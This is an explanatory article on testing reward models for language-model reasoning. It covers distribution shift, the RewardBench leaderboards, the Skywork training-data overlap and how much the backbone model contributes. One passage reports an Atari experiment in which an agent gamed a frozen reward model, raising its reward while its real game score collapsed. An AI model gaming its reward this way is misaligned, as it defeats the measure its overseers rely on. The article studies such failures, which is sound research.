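# Testing reward models on reasoning tasks: performance in and out of distribution, and comparisons from a shared backbone

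## What reward models do, and what in-distribution and out-of-distribution mean for them

A reward model scores or ranks the answers a language model gives to a prompt. Developers use the scores in two main ways. They can sample several answers to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of samples. They can also use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

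On some tasks a simple program can score answers, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with an answer key. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that such programs need a reference answer, which many problems lack, and usually don't check the intermediate steps. A learned reward model can score answers to new problems without an answer key, but its scores are useful only if they stay accurate on problems and answers unlike those in its training data.

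A short problem asks for the final price of a 40-dollar coat after a shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. One answer reads, "25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. 25% of 50 is 12.50, so it falls to 37.50." Another reads, "25% of 40 is 10, so the price rises to 50. The cut takes the same 10 off again, so it falls to 40." The problem, the two answers and a label marking the first answer as better make up a preference pair. Reward models are usually trained and tested on collections of such pairs.

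### Kinds of reward model

Nearly every reward model starts as a language model. Its backbone is the exact checkpoint it starts from, which may be only pretrained or also tuned to follow instructions.

To build a scalar reward model, developers add a linear head to the backbone, a small layer of weights that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. The model takes in a problem and one answer and outputs a score, such as 2.0. Lambert (2026) treats this as the default design in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Other writers call such models discriminative or explicit.

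A generative reward model keeps the backbone's ability to write and gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. On the coat problem, it might calculate 25% of 50 and then name the better answer. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained one version that names the better answer immediately and another that reasons first. Anyone who needs a numerical score can use the probability of the verdict word, or sample many verdicts and count the votes.

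An implicit reward model has no separate scoring part. Developers train a language model directly on preference pairs, most often by a method called direct preference optimization, and then read a reward from how much more probable an answer has become:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained model, π_ref a reference model (usually the same model before this training) and β a constant. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, set β to 0.03. An answer 100 times more probable under the trained model than under the reference model then has a reward of 0.03 × ln 100, or about 0.14. An answer that has become less probable has a negative reward.

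An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is right and gives one score for the whole solution, while a process reward model learns to judge each reasoning step. On the answer that ends at 40 dollars, a process reward model might give 0.95 to the opening step, which is correct, and 0.10 to the step that takes off "the same 10". Ranking whole solutions then requires a rule for combining the step scores. The average here is 0.525 and the minimum is 0.10, and the gap can be much larger in a long solution with a single fatal error. Both outcome and process reward models can be scalar or generative. The meaning of "outcome reward model" varies a little between authors. Liu and colleagues include models trained on pairs of answers, while Lambert keeps the term for models trained on separate right-or-wrong labels.

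### From scores to a loss and an accuracy

Scalar reward models usually learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r_c for the score of the better ("chosen") answer and r_r for the score of the worse ("rejected") one. The model's probability that the chosen answer is better, and the loss on that pair, are

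$$P=\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}},\qquad L=-\ln P$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer 37.50 and 0.5 to the answer 40. The difference is 1.5, so P = 1/(1 + e^−1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the scores swapped, P falls to about 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss, so it adjusts the scores most on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

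The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable.

Testers compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 count the same as 0.51 and 0.50. Guessing gets 50%, or 25% on tests that put one right answer among four. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used four-way choices, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose them for *RewardBench 2* to leave more room between good models and chance. The right answer has to outscore all three wrong ones, so a scalar reward model's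 four-way accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy over the three separate pairs.

The verdicts of generative judges that read both answers side by side can depend on which answer comes first. A common remedy is to run each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge picks the correct answer both times. A judge guessing at random would then pass 25% of pairs, rather than the 50% expected from a single run, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret without their chance level.

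Accuracy also doesn't measure how a reward model behaves once a policy trains against it. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not the most effective reward for training.

### What makes an item reasoning-intensive

An item is reasoning-intensive when the only way to find the better answer is to check a derivation, a program or a fact. In the coat pair, for example, both answers are grammatical, confident and about the same length, and they share a correct opening step. They differ on whether 25% of 50 is 12.50 or 10, which a reader can't settle from the quality of the writing.

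Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a test on this principle in *JudgeBench*. An answer must first follow the instruction, then be correct, and style counts only between answers that are equal on both. To get pairs where style reveals little about which answer is correct, they had a strong model, GPT-4o, answer each hard question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then paired right answers with wrong ones, which gave them 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

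The precaution is worthwhile because fluency affects both people and reward models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models across 69 changes of data and found that they typically gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, which is text that a language model can easily predict. This tendency partly explained why they did so well on very unfamiliar material. Favoring fluent text can help a reward model considerably on ordinary chat, where bad answers are often clumsy too, but it helps little on the coat problem, where the wrong answer is as fluent as the right one.

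### Four things that can shift

Test items are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the training data. The concern that reward models can fail out of distribution predates today's language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reported an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward the agent received from the model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a policy in training moves steadily away from the texts the reward model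 was trained on.

"Out-of-distribution" can refer to several kinds of change. Suppose a team trains a reward model on school problems about percentages. One language model wrote all the answers in short, plain prose, and the labels record whether the final number is right. Any of four things can change while the others stay the same: the kind of problem, the model that writes the answers, the style of the answers, or what the labels record.

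The prompts can change, as when an olympiad geometry question replaces the coat problem or the coat problem appears in another language. Lin and colleagues isolated this shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news stories, with the same annotators labelling both. The size of the effect depends on the change. Liu and colleagues report that in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), translating the prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.29%, while putting random words into the answers lowered it to 65.69%.

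A different model can write the answers, even if the question is still the coat problem. Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length. This shift is hard to avoid in practice because a policy's answers change as it trains. A reward model's benchmark score also depends on which model wrote the answers, even when the questions come from the same sources. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), one large reward model averaged 0.639 over five benchmarks on answers by Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.561 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku.

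The labelling rule can change between training and testing. Consider a third solution to the coat problem: "A rise and a cut of 25% always lose 2.50 dollars, so the coat costs 37.50." The answer is right, but the reasoning is wrong because the loss depends on the starting price. This solution is good under a rule that checks final answers but bad under one that checks steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) changes the rule further by testing reward models on creative writing. After answers with objective faults were removed, people labelled the rest for creative quality. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on this test, about chance. The average is approximate because the published table gives two of the models identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably a copying error. Even when the rule stays the same, the labels may miss what matters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models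 from Human Preferences* warned that a test labelled by the same people who labelled the training data shows only that the model fits those people.

The format or length of the answers can change. Suppose someone rewrites the two coat answers with headings, bullet points and a closing restatement, but leaves the arithmetic alone. A sound reward model would still rank them in the same order. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this with concise and verbose versions of right and wrong answers. There is reason to expect reward models to have difficulty with this, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as length had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

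A new benchmark usually changes several of these at once, so a single OOD score doesn't show which change lowered performance. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested new models and new tasks separately for a reward model that scores agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. It used AUROC, the chance that a successful run scores above a failed one. On runs by a model absent from training, average AUROC rose from 0.795 after training on one other model's runs to 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. On unseen benchmarks, the trained system did no better than an untrained one, however large the training pool.

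In-distribution and out-of-distribution describe distance from the reward model's own training data. The backbone was trained on far more text, which may include the test itself, a problem called contamination. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits this risk by using benchmarks that appeared less than a month before the backbone's release.

### Why a fall in accuracy cannot be read alone

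Say the percentages reward model scores 90% on held-out percentage problems and 70% on olympiad problems. Some or all of the 20-point gap may exist because olympiad problems are harder for any model, including one trained on thousands of them, rather than because they are unfamiliar to this one.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to split such a fall. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and S a set of items common in both. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on item x under the training labels, and R_Q(x) is the same under the test labels. The rise in error is then

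$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large when the test has more of the items that were already hard in training. The middle term is large when the test labels follow a different rule from those in training. The last term covers items that were rare or absent in training. Even this term mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty, because an item unlike anything in the training data may also be hard in its own right.

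An ID test and an OOD test can differ in difficulty before any reward model training takes place. Mahan and colleagues used held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, as the ID test and the public benchmark RewardBench as the OOD test. Their backbone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had no reward model training on either. Prompted to reason and then judge, it scored 67.75% on UltraFeedback and 75.18% on RewardBench, so the OOD test was easier for it by about seven points. A trained model that scored 74% on both would appear unaffected by the change in distribution, but relative to the backbone it would have gained about six points on the ID test and lost about one on the OOD test.

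Comparing two reward models on the same test avoids this problem. Anything that makes the olympiad set hard, such as long proofs or noisy labels, is present for both models. If both score 90% on percentages but one scores 70% and the other 80% on the olympiad set, the set's difficulty alone cannot explain the ten-point gap. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for value models, which are closely related to reward models and predict how much reward is still to come. After training on one mathematics collection, a generative design had only modestly lower error than a scalar one on familiar problems, but less than half the scalar design's error on the competition set AIME24. However, AIME24 is harder as well as less familiar, so the wider gap could partly reflect a design that works better on hard problems in general.

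### Matched comparisons and leaderboards

Testing reward models on the same data is not enough to isolate the effect of their type if they also differ in backbone or training data. *Beyond Correctness* attributes its best generative reward model's score of 81.8% on English writing to the reasoning the model writes before judging. But another 7-billion-parameter generative model from the same series, built on a different backbone, scored 56.8%. That 25-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between the best generative model and the scalar average. The scalar models also had different backbones and training data, so the table does not show how much of the difference in their scores comes from being scalar.

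A matched comparison holds the backbone, training examples and tests fixed and varies only the method, so it shows whether the method itself makes a difference for that backbone and data. In one such comparison, Mahan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write its own reasoning about the training pairs, then trained it in two ways. The model scored 67.4% on the in-distribution test when trained to imitate only the reasoning that led to correct verdicts, and 73.9% when trained on the contrast between successful and failed reasoning. The Think-RM experiments are also matched, with one backbone, one dataset and tests at three distances from the training data.

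A generative reward model and a scalar one can be trained on the same pairs and still have different data budgets, meaning different amounts or kinds of training material. Generative models often also learn from reasoning that a stronger teacher model wrote, which the scalar model never receives. If the generative model then performs better, the teacher's reasoning may explain part of its advantage.

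Leaderboards such as RewardBench and RewardBench 2 rank finished reward models, which helps people choose one to download. Researchers deciding how to build a new reward model also need to know whether a high score came from the backbone, the data or the method, and the ranking can't show this.

The result of a matched comparison applies only to the backbone used. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growth up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A team that compared the two only at the small size could pick the method that performs worse at the size it plans to use.

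## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: public leaderboards of finished models

A team mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched RewardBench, the first public leaderboard for reward models, in March 2024. Until then, developers usually tested a new reward model on held-out pairs from existing preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that annotators of the older datasets disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60% to 70%, and that several newer datasets had no test set. They wanted a test on "challenging, structured and out-of-distribution queries". Whether RewardBench is out-of-distribution for a given model depends on that model's training data, which a leaderboard open to everyone cannot control.

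### What RewardBench contains

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chat model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but answers a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
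| Reasoning | 1,431 | Reference solution or correct code | Wrong solution by a language model, or code with a bug |

The Reasoning category contains 447 mathematics pairs and 984 coding pairs, which cover 164 problems in each of six programming languages. Most of the material in all four categories comes from existing public datasets.

Each category's score is the pairwise accuracy on its pairs, except that mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning. The overall score is an average over the categories. At first it also included a fifth group, at half weight, of about 17,200 pairs from older test sets. Removing that group raised the score of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B from 89.0 to 90.8, the figure in later tables.

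Averaging by category gives individual pairs very different weights. Because there are fewer Chat pairs than coding pairs, one Chat pair moves the four-category average as much as five or six coding pairs.

Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models this way, ranging from 400 million to 70 billion parameters. They included scalar reward models, implicit reward models, and ordinary chat models prompted to act as judges. The top five in Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench*, included models built on Yi, Llama 2 and Mixtral, trained with different methods on different data. The leaderboard ranked them all by a single score, and no two adjacent models differed in only one respect.

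### Overlap with the training data: the Skywork case

By October 2024, a scalar model from Skywork AI led the leaderboard with a score of 93.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, had trained it from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma backbone on about 80,000 preference pairs. The RewardBench team told them, while they were writing their paper, that about 5,000 of their training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark.

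The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct the opening of a chat with no question in it, and the model generated both the user's question and the answers. A script from the leaderboard's maintainers found runs of seven or more words shared between 5,402 training prompts and 673 RewardBench prompts.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained on the remaining 77,000. The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 92.5 to 93.1. They conclude that removing the overlap improved their models and question whether it was contamination in the usual sense, since contamination should have inflated the earlier scores.

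The improvement is uncertain because the gains are about the size of the standard error, which is roughly half a point for an average at this level if the pairs are treated as independent samples. Two models tested on the same pairs can be compared somewhat more precisely than that. The gains were also uneven, with the larger model losing 1.5 points on Chat Hard and the smaller one losing 1.1 on Chat.

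On RewardBench 2, released in 2025 with mostly new prompts, the original 27-billion-parameter model scores 75.8 and the retrained one 75.3. The retrained model scores 3.3 points lower in mathematics, although its Reasoning score on the first RewardBench rose by two points. The retraining seems to have made little overall difference.

The cleaned dataset still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, down from 673. Liu and colleagues also removed every pair with a match and got almost the same scores.

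The script compared only prompts, so the overlap shows only that the Skywork models had trained on some of the test questions, not necessarily on the test's answers or labels. This is one reason the overlap may not have helped. ArmoRM, a former leader of the leaderboard, had labelled nearly three quarters of the training pairs, including all those from Magpie Ultra. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

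Even if the overlap left the average unchanged, RewardBench was no longer an out-of-distribution test for these models. Suppose a reward model has trained on the coat problem with a different pair of answers. It may have learned that 37.50 is correct, and can then pick the right answer on the test without checking the arithmetic. If the training label was wrong, it may have learned to prefer 40. The first case raises the score and the second lowers it, so over hundreds of prompts the effects can cancel out. The average is then a poor measure of how the model would do on questions it has not seen. Reporting accuracy separately for matched and unmatched test prompts would be a more direct check.

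Comparisons between models are also less fair because some models' training data overlaps with the benchmark more than others'. The same script found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and for 381 in Nectar, two datasets used to train many of the open models on the leaderboard.

### Exposure through the backbone

Nobody has established how the test prompts got into Magpie Ultra. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had been trained on them and reproduced some when generating questions. If so, cleaning the preference data solves only part of the problem, because a reward model's backbone may have been trained on the test prompts before reward training. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which belongs to the same family as the 405B model and may have been trained on the same text.

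Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark questions. They can instead use only recent tests, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* did with RewardBench 2 and others. A test released after the backbone is safer still, though even a new benchmark can reuse old questions. The dates have to be checked again for each backbone, because a test published in mid-2025 postdates a model from early 2025 but may be in the pretraining data of one from 2026.

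### Format cues, GPT-4 labels and saturation

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the first RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models.

One of their objections is that the better answers in the mathematics pairs put the final result in a LaTeX box, while the worse ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could learn to prefer the box and get these pairs right without checking the steps.

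Results on another benchmark suggest that the high Reasoning scores overstated what the models could do. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 96.1 on RewardBench's Reasoning category. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, Wang and colleagues list it at 59.2 in mathematics and 56.6 in code, where guessing would get 50. The code problems on both benchmarks come from the same collection, HumanEvalPack. Much of the drop in code must therefore come from the answers, not from unfamiliar problems.

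Wang and colleagues also object that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of the Chat Hard items. Many developers have used GPT-4 to label their training data too. For a reward model trained on such data, the labelling rule for these items is in-distribution even if every prompt is new. A model trained on human labels doesn't have that advantage, and some of its recorded errors may be pairs on which people disagree with GPT-4.

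Their last objection is that the benchmark is saturated: the best models had passed 95%, so only about 150 of the 2,985 pairs were left to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues scored 96.8% with an unreleased version, and wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores came from overfitting or from a better reward model.

High scores on RewardBench also did not carry over reliably to RM-Bench. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1 on RewardBench, the highest in its table, but only 70.9 on RM-Bench. Two generative models score lower on RewardBench but higher on RM-Bench: RRM-32B (91.2 and 84.0) and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model (91.0 and 85.0). Choosing among these three by RewardBench score would have meant picking the one that was 13 to 14 points worse on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a higher RM-Bench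 score for INF-ORM, 75.4, but that is still well below the other two.

Jiao and colleagues took this as a sign that scalar models plateau on reasoning. A later scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is evidence against that. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists it at 92.8 on RM-Bench, and at 96.0 when trained on a larger set of 40 million pairs. It has only 8 billion parameters, so neither a general limit of scalar models nor a lack of size explains INF-ORM's low score. The 96.0 also means that RM-Bench, which Wang and colleagues had recommended as a replacement for RewardBench, is close to saturation.

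### How RewardBench 2 differs

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots, which the WildChat project collected with the users' consent. They compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. Twenty language models generated most of the answers.

| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does | Source of the labels |
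|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Checking programs |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | Rubrics and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
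| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | Manual check |

Every domain except Ties has one right answer and three wrong ones per item. One Math item is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. In the right answer the triangle is acute and scalene, and in the three wrong ones it is obtuse. To find items like this, the researchers had several models write five solutions each, took the most common result as the answer key, and checked every item by hand.

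Ties differs in that each prompt has several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score all seven correct colors above every wrong one, without strongly favoring red over green.

These changes deal with some of the earlier problems. Language models still set the Factuality labels, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree, which reduces the influence of either model. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed, which probably removed many bad labels and perhaps some of the hardest items.

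Reasoning accounted for nearly half the pairs in the first RewardBench, but in RewardBench 2 Math makes up only about a tenth of the prompts, and there is no coding domain. Math has 183 items, so a three-point difference in its score is five or six questions.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. At least part of the drop comes from the four-way format, which requires a model to rank the right answer above three wrong ones, and not from unfamiliar material. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would beat all three about 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that scores the right answer too low will tend to rank several wrong ones above it. The real effect should therefore be smaller, though it could still account for much of the difference.

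New prompts are also not necessarily out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues took the general and science prompts in their training data from WildChat's published conversations, and much of RewardBench 2 consists of new prompts from the same source. For a reward model trained on that data, these prompts are close to in-distribution, although the answers and labelling rules differ.

### Signs of metric capture

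Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for reward models that others had released and for ones they had trained themselves. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models. The researchers see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark. This can happen without cheating if a team checks its RewardBench score after every change to its data and keeps the changes that raise it, including some that help only on that benchmark's items.

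For 17 of the models trained by Malik and colleagues, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. Three of those models were very weak, including some trained on deliberately reversed labels and one that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Extreme cases like these raise a correlation, and without them the published scores give about 0.90. The leading outside models score within a few points of one another on the first RewardBench, which lowers a correlation. Metric capture is a plausible explanation, but this difference in spread could produce some of the same pattern.

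### What the average hides

RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores. The figures for three models in the 2025 table show how much this average can obscure. The last row gives an overall score recalculated from the same domain scores, with every prompt counted equally.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
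| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| **Official average** | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| **Average per prompt** | 88.7 | 80.4 | 81.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model prompted to act as a judge, is 12.2 points ahead of the Skywork model in Math but 4.6 points behind overall. It trails by 17.9 points on Focus, which more than cancels its lead in Math. Someone who needs to select correct solutions to math problems would do better to start from the Math column than from the overall score.

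The choice of average also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro is three points ahead of INF-ORM in the official average, but slightly behind it when every prompt counts equally. INF-ORM does well in Safety and Focus, which have many prompts, and poorly in Math and instruction following, which have few.

This may partly explain why *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a RewardBench 2 score of 80.7 for INF-ORM and only 71.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. INF-ORM's score is close to its average per prompt, but Gemini's is about nine points below its average per prompt, so differences in prompting or scoring the judge probably matter too. Malik and colleagues prompted each generative model in two ways, asking it either to choose among the four answers or to rate each one separately, and reported whichever worked better.

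### RewardBench 2 in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the 2025 table, was still competitive a year later. *Skill-RM*, from June 2026, lists it at 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 82.3 for a system that judges by written rubrics and 70.1 for RRM-32B. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, uses the benchmark as one of five tests for a new kind of reward model.

Researchers have also started to use RewardBench 2 as development data. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a method for improving the written guidance given to a judge. The experiments leave out the Ties domain, use 100 items from each of the other five domains to develop the guidance, and test on the remaining 1,263. The split is legitimate, but the result is in-distribution because the development and test items come from the same source. The average also can't be compared with the official one, which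 covers all six domains.

### What leaderboards are good for

Running a leaderboard like this takes little compute. Malik and colleagues report that testing an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 minutes, and a 70-billion-parameter one about 30, on H100s, chips common in AI data centers. Public data and code also let outsiders find mistakes. The leaderboard's maintainers found the Skywork overlap by comparing their test with a published training set, and other teams can use the same script on their own data.

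Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions, told VentureBeat that benchmarks like these let users judge models on the "dimensions that matter most to them" (*Your AI models are failing in production*). It would also be sensible for users to test the models on a few dozen of their own problems with known answers.

Someone training a new reward model needs more than the ranking, because scores depend partly on the backbone. Skywork's second series includes two models of about the same size, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, which score 84.1 and 78.4 respectively on RewardBench 2. A developer who saw only the first score could easily credit the training data for points that depended on the backbone.

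## Forty base models trained on one dataset: how much the backbone contributes

A direct way to measure the backbone's contribution is to train many backbones on the same data. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues did this in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), using 40 chat models from ten developers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether Meta's Llama 3 was a good default, since more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 backbone in December 2024.

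### One dataset, forty backbones

They trained each backbone in two ways on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-annotated examples. In the first, they trained it for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers in which annotators had marked the better one. In the second, they trained it for two passes with regression, minimizing the squared error, to predict annotators' ratings of individual answers on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. They then combined the predicted ratings into one score with a weighted sum, using the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly.

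For each backbone they tried ten learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. This makes the comparison fairer, since a single rate would suit some backbones better than others. They tested the trained models on RewardBench and compared each Llama model with others of roughly similar size.

| Backbone size | Llama model | Bradley-Terry: Llama, then best in group | Regression: Llama, then best in group |
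|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6, 69.9 (Gemma-2-2B) | 67.8, 78.6 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9, 70.5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 77.7, 80.8 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| 6 billion and over | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7, 76.1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.2, 88.1 (Gemma-2-9B) |

Ahrabian and colleagues report a gain of 3% to 14% from replacing Llama. These figures match the gaps in percentage points, which range from 3.1 to 14.3. Relative to the Llama scores, the gains are 4% to 26%.

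Model size confounds the largest gap, because Gemma-2-2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B. But size doesn't explain everything. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat Llama-3.2-1B by six points under the Bradley-Terry loss with less than half as many parameters. The two models in the middle group differ by 13.6 points, although they are almost the same size.

Some of the spread under the Bradley-Terry loss probably reflects unstable training. The researchers saw more overfitting with this loss, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 54.5 with it, barely above guessing, compared with 78.9 with regression. The dataset is also small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 on RewardBench here, but 93.1 in Skywork's first series, which was trained on about 77,000 pairs. A low score in this study may therefore mean that a backbone needs more data, not that it makes a poor reward model in general.

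Searching through 40 backbones takes a lot of compute (the experiments used about 4,500 GPU-hours), so the researchers also tested whether a model's results on ordinary benchmarks predict how good a reward model it will make. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the reward model scores but were poor at identifying the best few backbones. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the parameter count did better, and its picks overlapped about 18% more with the true top five to ten. However, the researchers fitted and checked the final formula on the same 40 models, so it may do less well on new ones.

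### How this compares with gains from new methods

Papers that propose new ways to train reward models report gains of very different sizes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) is at the high end, with improvements of 7% to 14% from adding features to those the model extracts from the text. It measured these gains on ten language models, so a change of backbone can't account for them. They are in the same range as the gains from changing the backbone in the 40-model study, though the two studies use different metrics and test data.

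Elsewhere the gains are much smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared finished reward models that all derive from Gemma-2-27B but use different losses or modified designs. None had a higher average score than the team's own earlier model, which used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The closest in the main table, LDL-Reward, averaged 71.0 over seven benchmarks, against 71.2 for the earlier model. The team notes that this result covers only one series of models.

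A change of backbone can thus easily mask a gain of one or two points from a new method. The risk is greatest when a paper trains its own method on a recent backbone and copies competing scores from a leaderboard, where most models are older.

### Models from the same family

A fair comparison of two reward models requires the same backbone, because even backbones from the same family can produce different results. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from the Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are successive releases of the same size. The newer one scored 7.8 points higher with the Bradley-Terry loss but 1.1 points lower with regression.

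Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, found a similar problem while choosing a reward model for Nvidia's own training. They trained several of Alibaba's Qwen backbones with the same recipe and 82,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 93.2 with 14 billion parameters and 92.0 with half as many, while the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7 with 14 billion. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training concentrated on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences, although Qwen3 also scored lower in RewardBench's Reasoning category.

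The score of 91.7 was for Qwen3 in its direct-answer mode. In the mode where Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, the reward model scored 46.4, which is below chance. Both runs started from the same weights, so the low score suggests that the input format didn't match the training data, not that the backbone is weak. A matched comparison therefore has to use the same prompt format as well as the same checkpoint.

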